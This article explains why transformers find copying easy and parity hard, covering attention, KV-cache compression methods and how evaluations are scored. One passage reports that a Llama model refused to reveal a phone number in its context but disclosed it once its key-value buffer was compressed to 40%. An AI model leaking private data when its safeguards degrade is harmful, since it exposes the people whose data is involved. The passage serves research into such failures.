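# Copy and parity tasks as tests of transformer memory, and why parity is hard for attention

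## The copy task, the parity task and how a transformer remembers

Researchers use two small artificial tasks, copying and parity, to study what information a neural network keeps from a sequence and what it can do with that information. In the copy task, the network reads a string and reproduces it. In the parity task, it reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. The tasks are useful because it is easy to work out how much memory each requires, which is the whole string for copying and a single bit for parity.

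Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer stores information about every piece of text it reads, which suits copying. Parity gives transformers much more trouble even though it needs almost no storage, so how much a task requires them to remember is a poor guide to how hard it is.

### The two tasks

These models read and write in tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol, and in both tasks it is usually one digit or bit.

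In the copy task, a model reads a string of tokens and must write the same tokens in the same order, including any repeats. If it reads 7 3 3 9 and then a special token that marks the end of the input, it must write 7 3 3 9 and then a token that means "stop". Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, drew the length of each string at random between 1 and 24 tokens, so a model could not rely on one memorized length. Their longest example fills 51 positions, with 24 input tokens, their 24 copies, and one marker each for the beginning, the end of the input and the end of the output.

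Copy-task set-ups differ in what input the model receives while it produces its output. A transformer language model adds each token it generates to its own input, so when it reaches the third digit, its input includes the first two digits of its copy. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave their networks no input during the output phase, so the networks had to reproduce the sequence from memory.

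The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 contain three 1s, which is an odd number, so their parity is 1. The running parity, taken after each bit, is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new parity is the XOR of the previous parity and the next bit, where XOR gives 1 when its two input bits differ and 0 when they agree. A model can therefore be given the same four bits and asked to copy them, output their final parity, or output the parity after each bit.

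| Form of the task | What the model reads | What it must output |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer parity | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| Running answers | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Interleaved parity | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, one token at a time | the tokens in the even positions: 1 1 0 1 |

In the interleaved string, each input bit sits in an odd position and is followed by the parity so far. The second token repeats the first, and every later even token is the XOR of the two tokens before it. The fourth token is 1 XOR 0, which is 1; the sixth is 1 XOR 1, which is 0; and the eighth is 0 XOR 1, which is 1. Leviathan and colleagues call this version Parity* and score the model only on the even positions, because the bits in the odd positions are random and can't be predicted.

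Interleaved parity is far easier than single-answer parity because each answer depends on only two tokens, the previous answer and the current bit, however long the string is. Single-answer parity depends on every bit, so flipping any one of them flips the answer. The order of the bits doesn't affect parity, whereas copying is almost entirely about order.

### Attention and the context buffer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the base version, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The decoder, the half that generates text, has six layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

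Attention multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current position with the keys of all the positions that this one may read. A close match gives a large weight, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and QKᵀ is the table of match scores. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with d_k, which would slow training. The softmax replaces each score s by eˢ and divides by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1.

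Suppose a position attends to the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, and each value is the bit itself. If all four scores are equal, every weight is 1/4 and the output is 0.75. If the second score exceeds the others by 10, the second bit gets more than 99.9% of the weight and the output is about 0.0001, which is very close to that bit's value of 0. The same formula can therefore look up one position or blend many. Blending with equal weights gives the share of 1s, not their number.

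A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, so one layer can perform eight different lookups at the same time, with keys and values of 64 numbers each.

The feed-forward part then takes each position's vector x and computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ are learned. Replacing negative numbers with zero makes XOR possible. For two bits a and b, XOR equals max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1). Two 0s give 0, a single 1 gives 1, and two 1s give 2 − 2 = 0. Once attention has fetched the right two bits, the feed-forward part of a single layer can compute their XOR.

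The causal mask prevents a position from reading later ones. In training the model processes a whole sequence at once, so without the mask it could read the token it should predict. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

Nothing computed for an early token can depend on a later one, so the early token's keys and values never change. The model can therefore compute them once and keep them in the context buffer, also known as the KV cache. Every new token adds a key and a value for each head in each layer, or 6,144 numbers per token for a decoder with the dimensions above. A standard transformer never removes any of them. It compares each new query with the keys of all the tokens so far, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence length.

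A weighted average is the same whatever the order of its terms, so attention by itself cannot distinguish 7 3 3 9 from 9 3 3 7. The model also needs a positional encoding, a signal of each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a set of sines and cosines of its position, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π. For any fixed k, the same linear function turns the encoding of any position into the encoding of the position k steps later, and they expected this to make "k steps back" easy to learn. On translation, a learned table of positions did about equally well, but they hoped the sines and cosines would also work on sequences longer than those in training. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) compares five settings: no encoding, the sines and cosines, and three later schemes based on the distance between two tokens.

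### The recurrent alternative

Before the transformer, the standard network for sequences was the recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps a state, a vector of fixed size. At step t it computes a new state from the old state and the new token, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), and the new state overwrites the old one. The network then has no access to any information about earlier tokens that h_t does not contain.

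This is ideal for parity, because the state needs to hold only one bit, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 take it through 1, 1, 0, 1. Theorists call such a machine a finite-state automaton, which Delétang and colleagues define by a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition rule, a starting state and a set of accepting states. Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd".

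Recurrent networks are poorly suited to copying. Leviathan and colleagues describe the recurrent state as a constant-sized sketch of the history, which cannot hold an arbitrary string of any length. A second difficulty appears well before that limit. Gemici, Hung and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generative Temporal Models with Memory* that the same recurrent machinery has to preserve old information in a stable form and also compute with it for immediate use. Adding capacity can also require many more parameters, because in a densely connected network their number can grow with the square of the memory. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network from 1997, eases the conflict between storage and computation with gates. In its simplest form it adds g · i(t) to a stored quantity, where i(t) is the input and g is a learned gate. When g is zero, the stored quantity does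 not change. The gates protect what the state holds but do not make the state larger.

Transformers give up a running state mostly for speed. A recurrent layer must finish token 999 before it can start on token 1,000, so it needs n sequential steps to process n tokens. A self-attention layer processes all positions in a constant number of sequential steps, which lets training make full use of parallel hardware.

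But the saving comes with a restriction that matters for parity. Within one layer, position t cannot use what the same layer has just computed for position t − 1, only the output of the layer below. A partial result therefore moves up one layer each time it passes from one position to the next. Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer that flips a running bit token by token runs out of layers on long strings. For single-answer parity, it has to compute the answer from the stored tokens in some other way. A transformer can get around this restriction by writing partial results as tokens, because each token joins the sequence and passes through all the layers from the bottom, where later positions can read it.

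### Where the tasks came from

The copy task became part of this literature through work on neural networks with an external memory. Graves and colleagues gave a network a memory matrix that it could write to and read from, and copying was the first of the five tasks on which they compared it with an LSTM. The inputs were sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker. Because the vectors were random, a network could only succeed by storing them. The network read from its memory by taking a weighted average over the rows, much like attention in a transformer. The memory for the copy task had 128 rows, which the network could erase and reuse, while a transformer only ever adds to its buffer. From the network's reads and writes, Graves and colleagues concluded that it had learned roughly the algorithm a programmer would write, which puts each vector in the next free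 row, goes back to the first row, and reads the vectors out in order.

Parity is a much older test. Minsky and Papert (1967) used it in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* to analyse the perceptron, an early learning machine. As they put it in *Perceptrons* (1969), the machine decides by adding up evidence from many small experiments. Each experiment looks at some of the input points and returns 0 or 1, and the machine answers yes if the weighted sum of the results exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that no such machine can compute parity unless at least one experiment looks at every input point.

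Rearranging the points does not change parity, so the machine still computes parity after its weights are averaged over all rearrangements. The weighted sum then depends only on the number of 1s, and if each experiment uses at most K points, the sum is a polynomial of degree at most K in that number. For four bits, this polynomial must be positive at 1 and 3 but not at 0, 2 and 4. Switching between positive and not positive four times requires degree at least 4, so K must be 4, which means some experiment must use the whole input. The same reasoning works for any length.

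Parity then became a benchmark in the theory of circuits. Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, considered circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which a gate may take any number of inputs but the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Such a circuit can always compute parity by listing every input pattern with an odd number of ones, of which there are 8 for four bits and 524,288 for twenty. They proved that no such circuit can compute parity with a number of gates polynomial in the length of the input. Their proof fixes most of the inputs at random. The function left on the remaining inputs is still parity or its opposite, while the circuit simplifies until a whole layer can be removed, and repeating this leads to a contradiction. By contrast, polynomial-size circuits of this kind can add two binary numbers. A transformer also has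 a fixed number of layers, so the theorem suggests that parity may also be hard for it, but the result does not transfer directly because attention takes averages, which AND and OR gates do not.

### Expressivity and learnability

These proofs concern expressivity, which is whether some setting of a machine's weights solves the task. Learnability is whether training finds such a setting. One working set of weights is enough to prove that a transformer can express a solution, even if no training run would ever find it. Proving that it cannot means ruling out every possible setting, which a failed training run does not do.

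For the perceptron the two questions nearly coincide because, as Minsky and Papert noted was already known, its learning procedure will find a suitable setting of the weights if one exists. But parity showed that it may not do so in a reasonable time. If the experiments are tests of whether a given set of points is all 1s, the weights that parity requires at least double in size with every added point. Minsky and Papert calculated that learning the largest weight for n points takes at least 2ⁿ presentations of the all-ones pattern alone, which is more than a million for twenty points.

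Transformers and recurrent networks have no such guarantee. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on examples. Delétang and colleagues stress that this procedure cannot search all the settings, so a network that is universal in theory may not be universal in practice. Graves and colleagues had this problem with their own network, which could find a row of memory by its content or its location. Lookup by content is strictly more general, because a row's content can include its address, so adding lookup by location did not expand what the network could express. Yet they found that it was essential for some kinds of generalization.

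The distinction also affects how researchers report their experiments. Delétang and colleagues trained each network from ten random starting points and reported the best score instead of the average, because they wanted to know whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all, not how often it does.

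## How much each task needs to remember

### Counting the possible strings

When the input of a copy task ends, a model's memory must differ for every string it could have read. If two strings left the same contents in memory, the model would write the same output for both, and at least one of the copies would be wrong. An alphabet of V symbols allows Vⁿ strings of length n, and telling them apart takes log₂(Vⁿ) = n·log₂V bits. A random letter carries log₂26 bits, about 4.7, so 24 random letters need about 113. Allowing every length from 1 to 24, as Leviathan and colleagues did, adds less than a tenth of a bit, because all the shorter strings together increase the number of possibilities by only 4%.

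To compute parity, a model only needs to remember whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The strings 1 0 1 1 and 0 1 0 0 both contain an odd number of 1s, and their parities will still match if the same bits are added to both, so the model can treat them as the same string. One bit is therefore enough at any length. It is also the minimum, because the string may end at any point and even and odd strings need different answers. The two-state automaton for parity stores this bit.

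| Length of the random string | Copying letters | Copying 0s and 1s | Parity of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 113 bits | 24 bits | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 4,700 bits | 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| 100,000 | 470,000 bits | 100,000 bits | 1 bit |

The figures for copying assume that every string is possible and equally likely. If a model could rely on all 24 letters being the same, it would need to store only the letter and the length, about 9 bits. Ordinary text falls between these two cases because many of its words are easy to guess from the others.

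One task can require less memory than another but more computation. Gemici and colleagues compared two tasks in which a network saw a sequence of images of handwritten digits and had to recall something about the first five. One task asked for the images themselves. The other asked only whether each of the five digits was even or odd, so the network had to recognise the digits but store only five bits. They called this task parity recall, although it concerns the parity of each digit, not of a whole string. Networks with an external memory reproduced the images better than a recurrent network did, and the gap widened as the sequence got longer. On the even-or-odd task, all the networks did about equally well, even when the sequence ran to 50 images before the recall began. Gemici and colleagues concluded that external memory helps mainly when a task requires storing many bits.

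### Why a fixed-size state runs out

Recurrent networks and state space models, a newer family that processes long sequences efficiently, both have a state of fixed size. The counting argument limits what any such model can copy. A 4-bit state has 16 possible values, but there are 32 strings of five bits, so at least two of them must leave the model in the same state, and it cannot copy both.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a theorem. They define a fixed-state model by a finite set S of states, a rule that computes the next state from the current state and the next token, and a rule that reads an output token off the state. Once the input has ended, the model receives nothing except the tokens it writes itself. The state at that moment determines the first output token. That state and that token determine the next state, and so on until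 the copy is complete. The whole output is a function of a single state, so the model can produce at most |S| different outputs, where |S| is the number of states. At most |S| of the Vⁿ possible strings can then come out right, and on random strings

probability of error ≥ 1 − |S| / Vⁿ.

A model whose state holds fewer than n·log₂V − 1 bits therefore gets more than half of all strings wrong, so the state has to grow linearly with the length of the string. Below that size, the best possible accuracy falls quickly. A 100-bit state is only 13 bits too small for 24 random letters, but a model with that state can copy at most about one string in 7,000.

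The proof holds for any number of parameters and any amount of time per update. Extra parameters can't help, because they don't change with the string. But as Jelassi and colleagues point out, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Trained fixed-state models fail on much shorter strings, so lack of space explains only part of the failure.

The theorem does not limit transformers, because a transformer's context buffer grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies random strings with a buffer within logarithmic factors of the minimum size. But the decoder of Vaswani and colleagues stores 6,144 numbers for each token, or about 98,000 bits at 16 bits per number, while a random letter carries 4.7 bits.

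Copying asks for the whole string back. A task that asks for a single item needs less memory, but only if the model knows in advance which item it will need. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) uses this fact to prove a lower bound for attention. The proof starts from a known result about communication. Alice holds a table of bits with n rows and d columns, and she sends Bob one message. Bob must then report the bit at a position that Alice does not know. Her message must be as long as the table, up to a constant factor.

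Now suppose that some method could compute attention over n tokens with a much smaller memory. Alice could feed it her table, using each row as the value of one token, and send Bob the contents of the method's memory. Bob would enter one query that points in the same direction as the key of the row he wants. If he makes the query long enough, the softmax gives that row at least n/(n + 1) of the weight, which is 99.9% for 1,000 tokens, and he can read his bit from the output. Alice's message would then be shorter than the communication result allows. So any such method needs memory proportional to n·d, where d is the number of entries in a key or value, provided that d is at least a certain multiple of log n. With fewer entries, n keys cannot all differ enough for a query to single out one of them. The bound also holds for methods that only approximate the output of attention, but it is a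 worst-case result, and a particular text may well allow a smaller buffer.

### Memory need from one step to the next

In copying, the number of digits a model must remember rises and then falls. It climbs from one to four as the model reads 7 3 3 9 and stays at four when the end marker arrives. It can then drop by one with each digit the model writes, because each position is needed only once. On the longest strings of Leviathan and colleagues, the requirement peaks at 24 tokens and then returns to zero, but a standard transformer's buffer keeps growing through the whole 51-position sequence.

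In interleaved parity, the model never needs more than the last two tokens, which are the previous answer and the new bit. Once it has written their XOR, it can discard both and keep only the new answer.

Single-answer parity needs only one bit of memory if the machine updates a running parity at every token. A model that delays the calculation has to keep every bit, because if it loses one random bit it can do no better than guess. On long strings, a transformer mostly has to delay the calculation, because it cannot pass a running parity from token to token within a layer.

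### What selective attention learns to mask

Leviathan and colleagues asked whether a transformer could learn to remember only as much as a task requires. They cared more about quality than efficiency. Every token in the buffer contributes to attention's weighted average, so a model has to use part of its circuitry to filter out tokens it no longer needs.

In a standard attention layer, the weight that token c gives to an earlier token a depends on c's query and on the keys. A token b between them cannot lower that weight, even if b makes a obsolete, as when a sets a variable to 1 and b then sets it to 3. Selective attention lets b reduce the weight of a for every later token.

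1. It fills a table S, in which the entry S_ij measures how strongly token i masks the earlier token j. These numbers are the output of one of the layer's existing attention heads, which also goes on working as usual, so the method adds no parameters. Leviathan and colleagues chose this because a token often has reason to mask another just after it has read it.
2. It sets some entries to zero: all the negative ones, so that tokens can only reduce attention and never boost it; the column of the token that marks the beginning of the sequence; and the diagonal, so that no token masks itself.
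3. It adds up the masking that each token has received so far: F_ij = S_1j + S_2j + … + S_(i−1)j. The sum stops at i − 1, so the masking that a token performs affects only later tokens.
4. It subtracts F from the match scores before the softmax:

SelectiveAttention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k − F) V

Suppose four earlier tokens have equal scores and would each get a weight of 1/4. If the tokens in between have masked the second one by a total of 10, its weight falls to about 0.000015 and the other three get a third each. Since S has no negative entries, the total for a token can only grow. Training did not converge when negative entries were allowed. The other choices mattered much less. Letting tokens mask themselves made language models slightly worse, and letting them mask the beginning marker made little difference. Separate parameters for computing S gave the same or slightly worse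 results.

Variable Assignment, the task that shows the benefit of selective attention most clearly, requires more memory than parity but less than copying. The model reads a list such as y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5 and must then give the latest value of one variable. Leviathan and colleagues used 128 assignments to three variables with 1,000 possible values each, so a model only needs to remember the three current values, about 30 bits, at any time. After 1,000 training steps, a small transformer with selective attention had reached 100% accuracy and a standard one 26%. Both reached 100% by the end of training. When the test used only two possible values instead of 1,000, the standard transformer dropped to 70% and the selective one stayed at 100%. The standard transformer had learned a method that worked on the training distribution but not the general rule.

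The transformers trained on copying and interleaved parity, with or without selective attention, had three layers, three heads per layer and vectors of 192 numbers. Training ran for 65,536 steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 134 million sequences per task. Both kinds of transformer finished with about 100% accuracy on both tasks.

The accuracy scores therefore do not distinguish selective attention from standard attention, but the masking matches what each task needs to remember, as worked out above. On interleaved parity, the trained model masked everything except the last two tokens. On copying, it masked nothing in the string until the output began, and then masked each token as it was copied. This is evidence that a model can learn how much a task requires it to remember, at least on short strings and in a very small model. Leviathan and colleagues give no results on either task for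 strings longer than those in training.

We learn little from this result about how well transformers compute parity, because the interleaved string supplies every intermediate answer. A transformer could score 100% on this version and still be unable to report the parity of 24 bits in a single answer. The experiment tests retention, and interleaving suits that purpose because it writes the automaton's one-bit memory out as a token. On single-answer parity, masking everything except the last two tokens would destroy information the answer depends on, unless the model had already combined the earlier bits into its representations of those two.

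Masking a token does not free any memory, since the token stays in the buffer with a weight close to zero. To save memory, Leviathan and colleagues gave each layer a fixed budget of tokens. Once the budget is full, the layer deletes the token with the highest total in F each time a new one arrives. They reduced the budgets step by step, each time choosing the layer where a cut hurt predictions least, until the model predicted text only as well as a standard transformer. On web text, with 12-layer models and contexts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, this made the buffer 5, 7 and 8 times smaller. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards masking made it 16, 25 and 47 times smaller.

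The budgets were very uneven. In one model with a 512-token context, seven of the twelve layers kept 8 tokens each and one kept 168. Transformers that kept only the most recent tokens predicted text worse than the standard model, even when they kept 480 of the 512. Some layers of the selective models kept particular tokens for a long time.

### Copying as a test of smaller buffers

Selective attention has to be part of a model from the start of training. Much recent work instead shrinks the buffer of a finished model, which holds far more than the model needs. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model with 28 GB of parameters, whose buffer for 120,000 tokens takes about 33 GB. Identifying a token takes less than 20 bits in any vocabulary of under a million tokens, so the text itself would fit into 300 kilobytes.

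KVzip uses copying to decide which key-value pairs to delete from the buffer. After the model has read a text, KVzip feeds it an instruction to repeat the text, followed by the text itself, and scores each stored pair by the highest attention weight it receives at any point in the repetition. It then deletes the pairs with the lowest scores. The reasoning is that a buffer good enough to reconstruct the whole text should be good enough for any question about it. Attention was more concentrated during the repetition than during the first reading, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to knowledge in the model's weights that makes some lookups unnecessary. KVzip made the buffer three to four times smaller with negligible loss in question answering, retrieval, reasoning and code comprehension.

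One of their findings shows that copying is not a complete test. A Llama model with the full buffer refused to give out a phone number that appeared in its context, but it gave the number when only 40% of the buffer was left. The reduced buffer still held what the model needed to copy the text, but it had lost something that supported the refusal.

Repeating the whole text is slow, so two papers from October 2026 reprocess only part of it. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) has the model repeat only the first 2,000 or so tokens and estimate the other scores from queries and keys that it computed on the first reading. On the model Qwen3-8B, this reduced the extra time for 128,000 tokens from 77 seconds to 4. With 50% to 75% of the buffer deleted, accuracy stayed within 0.9 points of KVzip's. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) picks out informative tokens with a score that takes little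 compute, then reprocesses only those. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests on long texts, it scored more than 40 percentage points above the next best method with only 2% of the buffer left.

There is a theoretical reason why a guess about future use helps so much. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once attention can pick out single tokens, a method that compresses the buffer of keys and values without knowing anything about future queries cannot guarantee better accuracy across all cases than random sampling. Knowing the likely queries can improve the guarantee a great deal, and the repetition in KVzip amounts to an informed guess about them. How much this helps depends on the queries. A small buffer is enough if most queries go to a few tokens that stand apart from the rest, but little can be dropped if they are spread over many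 distinct tokens. Copying a random string is close to the second case because it needs every token.

Small buffers break down on random strings. *CentroidKV* (2025), which reports results with 25% to 75% of the buffer, found losses on two RULER tasks whose answers are arbitrary identifiers. *KVFetch* (2026) examines one of these tasks more closely, in which the model has to reproduce such a string exactly. The score was 99.2 out of 100 with the full buffer. With 40% of it, methods that rank tokens by a score got at most 4, and methods that also store a summary of what they delete got at most 12. The models usually found the right string and started to copy it, but soon made mistakes. The correct part of the answer averaged 31 tokens with the full buffer and between 5 and 11 with two of the pruning methods.

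The counting bound cannot explain these failures, because keeping 40% of the buffer in Kim and colleagues' example would still leave 13 GB for 300 kilobytes of text. More likely, the pruning removed the entries from which attention would have read the next token, and in a random string the neighbouring tokens give no clue to what is missing. Even small gaps can also spoil an exact copy. If each token had a 5% chance of being unreadable, a 31-token copy would be complete only about one time in five.

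## How difficulty on the two tasks is measured

Researchers measure how hard copying or parity is for a model in one of four ways: accuracy on strings of the lengths used in training, accuracy on longer strings, the number of training examples the model needs, or the accuracy of an already trained language model given the task in a prompt. A transformer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another for the same task. The result also depends on how a study scores the answers and on seemingly minor choices in the set-up.

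### Four ways to test a model

Accuracy at the training lengths shows whether training finds a solution that works on strings like those the model has seen. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compare seven theories of what transformers can do. They trained separate four-layer transformers on strings of six lengths from 8 to 256, using between 256 and 65,536 training examples, and tested each model on new examples of the same length. A good score on short strings is weak evidence of the model's method, because there are only 256 strings of eight bits and a model could memorize the parity of each one.

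A poor test score is more informative if the researchers also measure accuracy on the training examples. On eight-bit parity, the five models with the most examples got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right, so they had not memorized the answers. But training lasted only 2,048 steps, and the models might have succeeded with longer training.

Length generalization is a stricter test, because a memorized table of answers is useless on longer strings. Altabaa and colleagues trained on lengths from 8 to 32, tested up to 256, and counted a length as solved only if a single model passed at every test length up to that length. A pass is good evidence that the model has learned a general rule, though only up to the longest string tested. A failure can have several causes. Delétang and colleagues suspected that positional encodings were one, because the first-layer activations of a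 transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols looked similar at length 50 but completely different at length 150. To allow for this, Altabaa and colleagues tried nine positional encodings with each of three model sizes and graded the best combination.

An average over many test lengths can give a middling score that hides where a model breaks down. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) describes pretrained models given extra training in copying random strings of up to 50 symbols. As the strings got longer, the share of perfect copies stayed near 100% and then dropped abruptly, at a length that differed from model to model.

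The number of training examples a model needs can distinguish two models that both eventually reach 100%. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) defines N* as the size of the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 training runs learns the task almost perfectly. The 15 runs combine three learning rates with five random starting points, and a binary search finds N*. Each run may last up to 250,000 steps, and no test string appears in the training set. The main task is adding numbers modulo m, which is parity when m is 2.

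N* depends on the mix of string lengths in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave every string the maximum length, drew lengths at random, or used up all the short strings before moving on to longer ones. Transformers learned a single fixed length fairly efficiently but needed much more data for a mixture, because they learned a separate solution for each length. Recurrent networks shared what they learned across lengths. An N* measured at one fixed length can therefore make a transformer look much better at parity than an N* measured on a mixture. Neither measures performance beyond the longest training string.

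The fourth test gives the task to an already trained language model. Altabaa and colleagues described each task in words, added three solved examples of 12 bits, and asked for the answer on strings of 8 to 128 bits. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, none of their five models solved parity at 128 bits. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length, including parity. But a model that reasons can write down intermediate results, so it isn't solving single-answer parity in one pass.

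Prompted accuracy shows what a particular product can do but reveals much less about its architecture, because the score also depends on the training data, the wording of the prompt and how the model splits text into tokens. For example, small transformers learned to tell whether at least half the bits in a string are 1s, but the prompted models without reasoning failed at this on long strings. Small samples also add noise. Altabaa and colleagues used 128 strings per length, so a model that guessed parity at random would often score 55% at one length and 45% at the next.

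### Scoring the answers

Guessing scores 50% on single-answer parity. An exact copy of 24 random bits would come out of guessing about once in 17 million tries. Altabaa and colleagues therefore correct for guessing:

normalized accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

The score is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is 1/2 for parity with evenly mixed bits. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On parity, an accuracy of 52% gives a score of 4%, and the pass mark of 90% requires an accuracy of 95%. For tasks whose answer is a whole sequence, b is set to zero.

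The baseline b depends on the mix of bits. If only 1% of the bits are 1s, about 81% of all 24-bit strings have an even number of them, so a model that always answered "even" would score about 81%. The correction accounts only for constant answers, so a model with a better shortcut can still score well above zero without computing parity.

For copying, the main choice is between exact match, the share of strings copied without any error, and per-token accuracy, the share of tokens copied correctly. If errors are independent, a model with 99.9% per-token accuracy copies about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of 1,000-token strings perfectly, and about 98% of 24-token strings. If errors are not independent, the same per-token accuracy on 1,000-token strings can give an exact-match score anywhere from 0%, when every copy contains exactly one error, to 99.9%, when all the errors fall in one string out of every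 thousand.

Neither score can be worked out from the other, so it is best to report both. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) reports both, along with the accuracy in each quarter of the output, which helps show where errors build up.

Perplexity, a common measure of language models, can be almost perfect even when a copy is wrong. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each correct token. Suppose a model copies 1,000 bits and is almost certain of the right bit at 999 positions, but gives the correct bit at the remaining position a probability of 0.0001. The copy is wrong, but the average is only about 0.009, compared with 0 for a perfect model.

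In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer that confidently copies one sequence at every length must also copy some strings wrongly with almost the same perplexity. At every sufficiently large length, there is such a string that differs from the correctly copied sequence in a single bit. The proof covers most common positional encodings and assumes that the model always writes its most probable token.

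They also tracked a transformer through 5,000 steps of training on parity. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings, higher perplexity went with higher accuracy, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

### Correct prefixes and compounding errors

When a language model generates text, it reads its own earlier tokens. In training, it usually gets the correct earlier tokens instead, which is called teacher forcing. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces the method to Williams and Zipser (1989). Some studies also use teacher forcing in tests because it is quick. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that a single pass through the model then gives all the answer tokens at once.

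Teacher forcing hides the damage that one mistake does to later answers. Suppose a model computes running parity and makes one mistake, at the third step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers if the model reads the correct previous answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers if it reads its own previous answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

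If the model makes a mistake at the third step of the parity task, only that answer is wrong with teacher forcing. Without it, every answer from the third step on is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. A model that makes an independent mistake in 0.1% of its steps has an accuracy of 99.9% with teacher forcing. Without it, the model gets the final parity of 1,000 bits right only about 57% of the time, because the answer is right only when the number of mistakes is even.

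Exact match gives the same score whether the model is given the correct prefix or generates its own, provided it always writes its most probable token. A model that gets every token right when given the correct prefix will produce that same prefix itself.

### Set-up choices that change the result

A random string of 24 letters has 23 pairs of neighbouring letters out of 676 possible pairs, so most of its pairs occur only once. A string of 24 bits has only four possible pairs, so it must repeat them. Binary strings need less memory to copy, but their positions are harder to tell apart. A string made mostly of 0s repeats itself more than an evenly mixed one. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) therefore tests copying on evenly mixed binary strings and on ones where one symbol can be more common than the other.

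A model may write the right symbols and then fail to stop. Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, trained transformers to find the most frequent symbol in a string and repeat it until the output was as long as the string. On strings of 41 to 50 and 91 to 100 symbols, both longer than those in training, no output was exactly right. When Cheng imposed the correct output length, 93% of outputs were right in the shorter range and 90% in the longer. But the output in this task is very repetitive, and across 137 artificial tasks on binary strings, imposing the length mainly helped tasks with repetitive outputs, while accuracy on the others stayed near zero.

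Delétang and colleagues take their headline scores from the best run, but only an average shows what to expect from a single run. Their simple recurrent networks scored 100% on parity in the best run and 95.5% on average. Failure in even the best run is stronger evidence of difficulty than a low average. Picking the best of many runs favours lucky ones, but luck alone would not reach a high pass mark. If 135 models each guessed the parity of 1,024 strings at random, the best would probably score about 54%.

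A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model reads it, often merging several characters into one token. If it merged 24 bits into eight groups of three, the model would have to know the parity of each group before it could combine them. Copying the same string would take eight tokens instead of 24. The same characters can also become different tokens depending on the surrounding text. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives the example of the separator "-.", which is one token on its own. That token does not occur in "a-.-.b", and a model asked to split this text at the separator got it wrong.

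Ideally, a model's response would depend only on the string, not on how the tokenizer splits it, a property that *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls tokenization invariance. Real models fall short of this, so a model may fail a parity test partly because the tokens obscure the individual bits. Altabaa and colleagues put spaces between the bits, which usually gives each bit its own token. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a tokenizer that makes every digit a token, so an eight-bit string is exactly eight tokens. A model can also copy a text correctly using different tokens, so an exact-match test of copying should compare the text rather than the tokens.

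### Parity and string duplication on one scale

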